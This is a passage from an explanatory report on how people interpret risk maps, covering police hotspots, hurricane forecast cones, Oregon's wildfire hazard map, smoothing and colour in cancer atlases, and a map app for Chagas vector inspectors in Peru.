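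$$\frac{99/164}{3{,}971/14{,}983} = 2.28$$

The odds of being inside a Waymarker were more than twice as high for a hot segment as for an ordinary one. The Waymarkers covered 21% of all segments and 38% of the hot ones, so the officers did better than chance overall. But in Londonderry, the largest town, the odds ratio was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.21), so the Waymarkers there were no better than areas drawn at random.

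The 98% figure also makes the officers look worse than they were. Even if their Waymarkers had included every hot segment, about 94% of the segments inside would still have been ordinary, because only 263 segments were hot. The Waymarkers were much too large for the purpose, and one covered most of the town of Strabane.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the officers, because they usually drew a Waymarker for about four weeks in response to a current problem, while Macbeth identified the hot segments from a much longer period. The officers were also scored against the recorded hotspots, so they could at best match them. Researchers would have to score both data and experience on later crimes to find out which predicts better.

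Past crime seems to be a good guide overall. Across segments with any recorded incidents, crime counts in one year correlated at about 0.8 with those in another. For domestic burglary, the correlations were zero or slightly negative, partly because Macbeth left out segments with no burglaries in any of the three years. If most of the remaining segments had just one, a burglary in 2012 would usually mean none in 2013. Macbeth and Ariel later published a journal version of the study, *Place-based Statistical Versus Clinical Predictions of Crime Hot Spots and Harm Locations* (2019).

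### Where residents think crime happens

Residents have less access to crime records than police do, and their beliefs about crime depend more on where they go. In *Analysis and mapping of crime perception*, Vallejo Velazquez, Kounadi and Podor (2020) asked 113 people in an online survey to draw the areas of Budapest they considered safe or unsafe, along with their daily routes. Compared with police records of 42,805 street crimes from 2017, the participants' judgments had an overall accuracy of only 39%.

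People were more likely to call a place unsafe if it was farther from their usual route. Each additional block, about 230 m, raised the odds by roughly a quarter. They were also more likely to call a place unsafe if it was farther from a recorded hotspot, the opposite of what one would expect if they knew where the hotspots were. These estimates are less certain than they look, because the researchers divided the drawings into 68,032 small squares and analysed them as separate observations, even though one person who drew a large area could supply thousands of squares.

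The standard for accuracy is also questionable, because the researchers classified blocks by the number of crimes, not the number per person. Someone who walks past a busy railway station every day and calls it safe may be right about their own risk, however many thefts happen there. Vallejo Velazquez and colleagues acknowledge that walking through a place with a high density of crime doesn't necessarily raise someone's risk of becoming a victim, but they would still count the person at the station as wrong. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore come from the researchers treating density as risk.

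The records can be incomplete as well. Porter (2020), in *Where's the Crime?*, compared calls to the police with the hotspots named by 35 people who knew a neighbourhood well, including officers, residents and former offenders. All three groups named a corner shop that did not stand out in the call data and would have looked like one of the area's quieter places on a heat map of calls. The shop had few occupied homes around it and people avoided it, so hardly anyone may have been nearby to call the police.

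## Reports from maps in public use

The Milwaukee participants had nothing at stake in the map. When an agency publishes a map, people may use it to decide whether to evacuate, or blame it for the price of their insurance. Reports from these cases can show that a misreading happened and that it mattered, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because confused or angry readers attract more attention than people who read the map correctly. The reports also rarely show that the map caused what people did, since nobody knows what the same people would have done with a different map.

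### The hurricane cone

Until 2002, the National Hurricane Center mapped a hurricane's expected path as a single line, and experts urged the public not to focus on it. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*, says the cone of uncertainty did much to fix that problem, but it also introduced other problems.

Forecasters draw the cone by placing circles along the storm's expected path, up to five days ahead, and enclosing the area the circles sweep out. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the errors in the official forecasts of the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours, 95 (176 km) at three days and 200 (370 km) at five days.

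Every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same circles, however hard it is to forecast. The cone also covers only the path of the storm's centre, so a small hurricane and a huge one on the same path have identical cones. As forecasts improve, the cone gets narrower. Most of the Atlantic circles shrank by 4 to 8% between 2025 and 2026. Because hurricanes haven't become smaller, more of the dangerous area may now lie outside the cone.

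Each circle in the cone has about a two-thirds chance of containing the storm's centre at its forecast time. Henson applies this figure to the whole cone, writing that the centre should stray outside it about a third of the time. The chance that the whole path stays inside the cone could be higher or lower than two-thirds. A storm that follows the expected path too slowly can miss its three-day circle and still be inside the cone, according to an older definition page from the National Hurricane Center. But a storm that is inside the cone on day three may leave it on day four.

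Hurricane Ian caused heavy damage outside the cone in 2022. Less than 36 hours before landfall, the official forecast had Ian striking near Tampa Bay. The storm veered towards the right-hand edge of the cone and came ashore near Fort Myers. Its storm surge (seawater that the wind pushes onto land) caused major flooding as far south as Naples. Ian killed at least 161 people and did $112 billion of damage. Henson uses Ian to illustrate the "containment effect", the belief that all possible tracks and serious harm lie inside the cone.

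Ian shows why this belief is dangerous, but the death toll doesn't measure how many people held it. Some victims may have misread the cone, while others may never have seen it or may have had no way to leave. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know what people saw and believed before the storm.

Surveys are better evidence of how common the belief is. Henson cites a survey that Evans and colleagues published in 2022, in which nearly half of more than 2,800 Floridians thought the cone showed every possible track. Better-educated people were more likely to misread some parts of the cone. The survey results are consistent with the experiments in which people judged places outside the cone to be safe.

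The cone suggests that people can see a weather map for years without learning what it leaves out. Floridians have had plenty of opportunity to learn what the cone means. In the five days when Hurricane Irma was approaching Miami in 2017, the cone received more than 70% of the page views on the center's website. Bell and colleagues were more optimistic in 2006, when they argued that weather maps had "subtly educated the public" about probability and smoothing, and that health maps could build on this success.

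### The cone in the 2026 season

In 2026 the standard cone graphic began to show hurricane and tropical storm warnings inland as well as along the coast. Henson gives the example of a redrawn map for Hurricane Milton in 2024, where the hurricane warning extends almost all the way across Florida and includes Orlando. Pink and blue diagonal lines mark places that have both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning, so that people with the lesser warning don't assume they will escape hurricane winds.

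The cone now has a single shading for all five days. On Pacific versions of the cone, the National Weather Service previously used white for the first three days and dots for the last two.

The National Hurricane Center tested the new graphic for two seasons and reports that users strongly supported the inland warnings. It also cites social science research that recommended them. Users' support doesn't prove that people read the graphic correctly. The inland warnings should help with one part of the containment effect, because they can extend beyond the edge of the cone, but they do less to correct the belief that the storm's centre must stay inside it.

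The center also issued an experimental cone alongside the standard one and invited comments until 30 November 2026. The experimental cone uses ellipses instead of circles because errors in a storm's forecast speed and direction differ in size. The ellipses are meant to contain the storm's center 90% of the time, instead of two-thirds of the time.

Simply enlarging the circles would have made the cone much wider. If forecast errors are normally distributed and equally large in every direction, the chance that the centre falls within a distance *r* of the forecast is

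$$1 - e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in each direction. A circle that contains two-thirds of the errors has a radius of 1.48σ, and one that contains 90% has a radius of 2.15σ. Every circle would have to grow by about 45%, for example from 95 to 138 nautical miles at three days. Many more people would then find themselves inside a cone year after year without being hit, and some might stop paying attention. With ellipses, the cone gets longer but not much wider, because most of the error four or five days ahead is in the timing.

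The meaning of the 90% is not entirely clear. The center bases the two axes of each ellipse on the 90th percentiles of the two kinds of error. If the axes simply equal those percentiles, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, each ellipse will contain the storm's centre only 74% of the time, because the forecast can miss in either of two ways. The whole cone would contain the storm's centre more often than that at any given time, because a storm that is only early or late usually stays between the cone's sides.

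### Wind, surge and storm outlooks

The center's wind-probability maps can show that a town outside the cone is still in danger. The center's list of changes for 2026 includes none to these maps. They probably have far fewer readers than the cone, since all the center's pages other than the cone's together got less than 30% of the views before Irma. A lack of reported misreadings would therefore be weak evidence that the maps are clear.

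The center's map of possible storm-surge flooding is easy to mistake for a definite forecast. Its colours show the depth that the water at each place has a 10% chance of exceeding. The water on a street coloured for six feet will probably be shallower than that. A single storm is also unlikely to flood every coloured street to the depth shown, because the map combines many simulated storms that come ashore in different places.

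On a related map of peak surge, the colour depends only on the top of the forecast range, so a stretch of coast forecast to get one to six feet would look the same as one forecast to get four to six feet.

In 2026 the center also split an overly wide class on its outlook map, which marks disturbances that might develop into tropical cyclones. The map used to put a yellow X on every disturbance with a chance below 30%, even if the chance was close to zero. Disturbances that forecasters don't expect to develop within a week now get a grey X.

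### Oregon's wildfire map

The Oregon Department of Forestry published the first wildfire risk map of the whole state on 30 June 2022. The legislature had ordered the map in Senate Bill 762, passed in 2021. It placed every property in one of five classes, from no risk to extreme risk. The department withdrew it on 4 August after an outcry from property owners.

In 2023 the Oregon legislature renamed the state's wildfire risk map a hazard map and reduced its five classes to three. The Oregon Department of Forestry published the new version on 7 January 2025, and the legislature voted to repeal it within six months. Governor Tina Kotek signed the repeal, Senate Bill 83, in July 2025.

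Both versions were based on how likely a place was to burn and how intense the fire would be, given its climate, weather, terrain and vegetation. The model did not include the houses, so two neighbouring houses could be in the same class even if one had a metal roof and bare gravel around the walls and the other had wooden shingles and a hedge against the window. Some owners took the class as a judgement on their own house and objected that it ignored the work they had done. They had mistaken the hazard at the location for the risk to the house, but the state had encouraged the mistake by calling the first version a risk map.

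Many owners also blamed the map when insurers raised their premiums or refused to renew their policies. Oregon's insurance regulator asked the companies in 2022 and found that none were using the map to set prices or choose customers. Insurers had their own models of wildfire risk. A 2023 law prohibited them from using the state map to cancel policies or raise premiums.

An owner who had lost a policy could easily have blamed the map by mistake, because the state and the insurers were both likely to rate the same dry, wooded places as dangerous. Insurers were banned from using the map, but they could still reach similar conclusions with their own data. The ban also left open whether an official label of high hazard might put off a buyer, which was a reasonable concern.

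Other objections didn't depend on misreading the map. Farmers complained that the first version treated irrigated fields as if they could burn like dry grass, and the mapmakers adjusted for irrigation in the second. The map also had legal consequences. On the 2025 version, about 106,000 properties, or 6% of the state's total, were both in the high-hazard class and in areas where buildings meet or mix with flammable vegetation. Their owners faced rules about clearing vegetation and using fire-resistant materials in new buildings. Following all these rules would not lower a property's class, because the class described its surroundings. That is a sensible way to map hazard, but it can seem unfair when the class also determines an owner's legal duties.

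The repeal therefore doesn't show that Oregonians misunderstood the map. An owner could have understood it and still wanted the rules attached to it repealed. Complaints and appeals can't show how common each misreading was, because people whose homes were in the low-hazard class had little reason to file one.

### Why cancer atlases smooth their figures

The makers of cancer atlases have tried to prevent misreadings before publication. Most of these atlases shade whole districts, but many smooth the figures across neighbouring districts, so their readers face some of the same problems as heat map readers.

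*Developing the atlas of cancer in Queensland* (Cramb, Mengersen and Baade, 2011) describes an atlas in which the colours for new cases show the number of cases in an area divided by the number expected if people of each age there got cancer as often as in the whole state. The state average is 100%. Queensland's 478 areas had 1,464 cases of oesophageal cancer among men in ten years, or about three per area. With so few cases, the ratios are unstable, as burglary rates are in places with few households.

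The national atlas has the same difficulty. *Development of the Australian Cancer Atlas* (Duncan, Cramb and colleagues, 2019) reports that 660 of its 2,148 areas, nearly a third, had no cases of liver cancer among women in ten years. Without smoothing, those areas would appear to have no risk. Smoothing moves each area's figure towards those of its neighbours or the overall average, which makes the figures more stable and helps protect patients' privacy.

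The mapmakers have to choose how much to smooth, as an analyst does when choosing a bandwidth. Cramb and colleagues tried six settings for each type of map. The table gives the lowest and highest values across all areas for oesophageal cancer in men, as percentages of the state average.

| Setting | New cases | Risk of death within five years of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Most smoothing tried | 87 to 141 | 98 to 102 |
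| Setting chosen | 80 to 181 | 75 to 128 |
| Least smoothing tried | 56 to 455 | 63 to 141 |

The atlas has five colour classes, with breaks at 10% and 30% above the average and at the equivalent points below it. The map of deaths would have been a single colour with the most smoothing, but with the least, the same data would have put areas in both the highest and the lowest class. Cramb and colleagues had good reasons to avoid some of these extremes, since the least smoothed model of new cases fitted the data worse than the others and the most smoothed model of deaths often failed to reach a stable answer. But a reader of the finished map cannot tell how different it could have looked with more or less smoothing.

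*Small-area methods for investigation of environment and health* (Piel, Fecht and colleagues, 2020) shows two maps of leukaemia in women from the *Environment and Health Atlas for England and Wales*. Areas of higher and lower risk are hard to see on the map of raw figures and much easier to pick out on the smoothed map.

### Colours and uncertainty in the atlases

The atlas for England and Wales uses orange for higher risk and purple for lower risk. Its makers held workshops with likely users and chose these colours over red and green, partly because people with colour-vision deficiency can tell them apart. They also wanted to discourage people from reading the map as "dangerous vs safe". Green might have suggested that an area with 10% less cancer than average was safe, although many people there still get cancer.

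The Australian atlas runs from blue through yellow to red, with yellow for the national average. The darkest red starts at 1.5 times the average and the darkest blue at the average divided by 1.5, or two-thirds of it, so the two are equally far from yellow. The makers checked the colours with a colour-blindness simulator and consulted users in focus groups and workshops. Still, the New Zealand officials who took blue to mean safe on an ash map might well make the same mistake here, where blue means below-average risk.

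The two Australian atlases also deal with uncertainty in different ways. Cramb and colleagues considered mapping the probability that each area's risk exceeds a certain value, such as the state average. This probability shows how sure the statisticians are that the risk is above that value, unlike the exceedance probability on a hazard map. Cramb and colleagues rejected the idea because such maps are hard to interpret and don't show how large the risk is.

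Suppose a large suburb has a cancer rate 5% above average, and because it has so many residents, statisticians are 99% sure that the rate really is above average. A small town has a rate 40% above average, but they are only 87% sure. A map of these probabilities would colour the suburb darker, although the town probably has the more serious problem. The Queensland atlas therefore maps the size of the difference and shows the uncertainty in separate graphs. This seems sensible, but its makers based the decision on their own judgement rather than on a test of both kinds of map with readers.

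The Australian atlas puts both on one map. It covers each area with a layer of pale yellow, the colour of the national average, and makes the layer thicker where the difference from average is less certain. If *P* is the probability that an area is above average, the opacity of the layer is

$$1 - 2\,|P - 0.5|$$

Where *P* is 50%, the layer is fully opaque and hides the area's own colour. It is 80% opaque where *P* is 60%, and 26% opaque over the small town, where *P* is 87%. The layer is on by default, but users can switch it off.

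This prevents an uncertain estimate from standing out as a bright red hotspot, but it also gives pale yellow two meanings. An area may be pale because its cancer rate is known to be close to average, or because the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the rate is high or low. A resident of a remote area could easily mistake an uncertain rate for an average one. Fading had a similar effect in the aftershock experiment, where most readers treated the uncertain places as safer.

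Large areas can mislead readers too. Areas in the Australian atlas range from less than one to 520,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Spain. A desert area with a few thousand residents can therefore take up more of the map than all of Sydney. Duncan and colleagues added charts that summarise the results by region, and planned maps that resize areas to reduce the problem.

### What the atlases compare

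People looking at a cancer atlas will naturally compare one town with another. Cramb and colleagues warn against this, because each colour shows only how an area compares with the state average.

Suppose a cancer affects 1 in 1,000 young people and 10 in 1,000 old people across the state. In two towns, young people have twice the usual risk and old people have the usual risk. The first town has 9,000 young people and 1,000 old people, so it has 28 cases against an expected 19, a ratio of 1.47. The second has 1,000 young people and 9,000 old people, so it has 92 cases against an expected 91, a ratio of 1.01. The atlas would colour the first town as a problem area and the second as average, although a person of any given age has the same risk in both.

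Adjusting for deprivation can change the colours even more. Piel and colleagues show two maps of lung cancer in men in England. The first adjusts only for age and has many areas of very high or very low risk. The second also adjusts for deprivation, and far more of it is white, the colour for average risk. Smoking is more common in deprived areas, so adjusting for deprivation also removes part of the effect of smoking.

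If a deprived area has 60 cases of lung cancer, and 40 would be expected from its residents' ages, the first map gives it a ratio of 1.5. If 58 would be expected once deprivation is also included, the second map gives it 1.03. A researcher looking for an unknown cause of lung cancer may need the second map. A resident who saw only the second map could wrongly conclude that lung cancer was no more common in the area than elsewhere.

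The makers expected some of these misreadings, and the others follow from how the maps work. The accounts of the atlases don't include the number of readers who made these mistakes. Bell and colleagues recommend asking likely readers questions about a health map before its release, including some designed to reveal misinterpretations. The workshops helped the makers choose colours and wording, but a scored test would have given better evidence of whether people understood the result.

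### A map for house inspectors in Arequipa

In Arequipa, Peru, health inspectors search houses for *Triatoma infestans*, an insect that spreads Chagas disease. The insect became rare after a campaign treated more than 70,000 houses with insecticide, and inspectors then had to look for the few places where it might return. *Integrating evidence, models and maps to enhance Chagas disease vector surveillance* (Gutfraind, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) describes a phone app that shows inspectors a map with a coloured dot for every house.

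The colours run from light yellow to dark red, with labels from "lowest" to "highest" risk. A model estimates each house's risk from past inspections, the results for nearby houses, and whether the household took part in the insecticide campaign. The app then ranks the houses by this estimate and gives each of the five colours to a fifth of them, so in a neighbourhood of 500 houses, 100 are always dark red, however rare the insect is.

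The model starts from an expected rate of about one infested house in 1,000. At that rate, the 500 houses would include 0.5 infested houses on average. Even if all the risk were in the 100 dark red houses, their average chance of infestation would be only 0.5%.

An inspector choosing the next house in an assigned neighbourhood needs only the ranking. The ranking would mislead a supervisor who used the colours to decide which neighbourhood needed more inspectors, or a resident who learned that their house was dark red. Residents are less likely to be misled because only authorised staff can open the maps. The makers can set the app to show absolute risk instead.

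Gutfraind and colleagues tested the app with eight inspectors, who each used it for one week and a paper map for another, in different areas. The odds that a visited house was in one of the two highest-risk colours were about 2.7 times as high with the app as with the paper map. Five inspectors visited a significantly larger share of these houses with the app, two showed no clear difference, and one visited a smaller share.

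The last inspector's result had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, but the researchers attribute it to the route. With the paper map, this inspector had started at the lowest house number, which happened to be in a large cluster of high-risk houses. Similar coincidences could have affected the other results, because the tests treated neighbouring houses as independent. Maps of the inspectors' movements are stronger evidence that they used the colours. Some skipped low-risk houses between high-risk ones, which they rarely did with paper maps. One worked through the colours in order, from the lowest risk on the first day to the highest on the fifth.

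The pilot could not show whether the app helped inspectors find more insects. They found only one infested house in the two weeks, and the inspector who found it was using a paper map.

### Paying inspectors to follow the colours

Inspectors who went only to houses marked dark red might miss an infestation in a part of the neighbourhood that the model had wrongly rated as safe. In *Incentivizing optimal risk map use for Triatoma infestans surveillance in urban environments*, Arevalo-Nieto, Sheen and colleagues (2022) therefore tested rewards that encouraged inspectors both to choose high-risk houses and to cover the whole area. They ran four trials, the first three with six inspectors and the last with nine.

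The app measured coverage by drawing triangles between the inspected houses and counting the uninspected houses in the largest triangle. In the first trial, inspectors earned money for keeping this number low and for inspecting "secret" houses, which were more likely to be in the high-risk colours. The number fell from an average of 53 without rewards to 18 or fewer, but the inspectors did not choose riskier houses.

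In the second trial, a fixed payment that rose with each colour did lead the inspectors to choose riskier houses. In the third, the researchers made the secret houses much more valuable. One inspector then made 95% of inspections in the darkest colour and neglected the rest of the area, while the other five inspectors' choices did not change significantly.

The fourth trial used points modelled on poker hands. Inspectors earned 100 points for good coverage, 100 for choosing high-risk houses, and 300 for doing both, and 500 points could be exchanged for half a day off. The poker points led inspectors to choose riskier houses than a reward for finding an infested house did, and the largest gap fell from 68 houses to 33.

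All the inspectors had used the app for at least a month, and their response to the fixed payment suggests that they understood which colours meant higher risk. When they didn't follow the colours, they may have had other reasons, such as a long walk between dark red houses, so researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone has misread a map. The poker trial came last, when the inspectors had more practice with rewards, and each scheme lasted only a week. Arevalo-Nieto and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether inspectors find more infested houses when they cover an area better and choose higher-risk houses.

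Later figures suggest that even a dark red house is very unlikely to be infested. *Barriers to surveillance and control of re-emergence of the Chagas disease vector* (Tamayo, Paz-Soldán and colleagues, 2025) reports that several data-guided inspection projects, including these trials, searched more than 8,000 households and found three infested, or about one in 2,700. This is well below the rate assumed in the model.

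Tamayo and colleagues also interviewed inspectors, health officials and residents about how inspections work outside research projects. Inspectors must visit 20% of the houses in their area each year, but nobody tells them which ones. They often lack money for transport, and their managers give them other jobs. Many choose houses close to the health centre, and officials suspect that some inspectors have invented visits to meet the quota.
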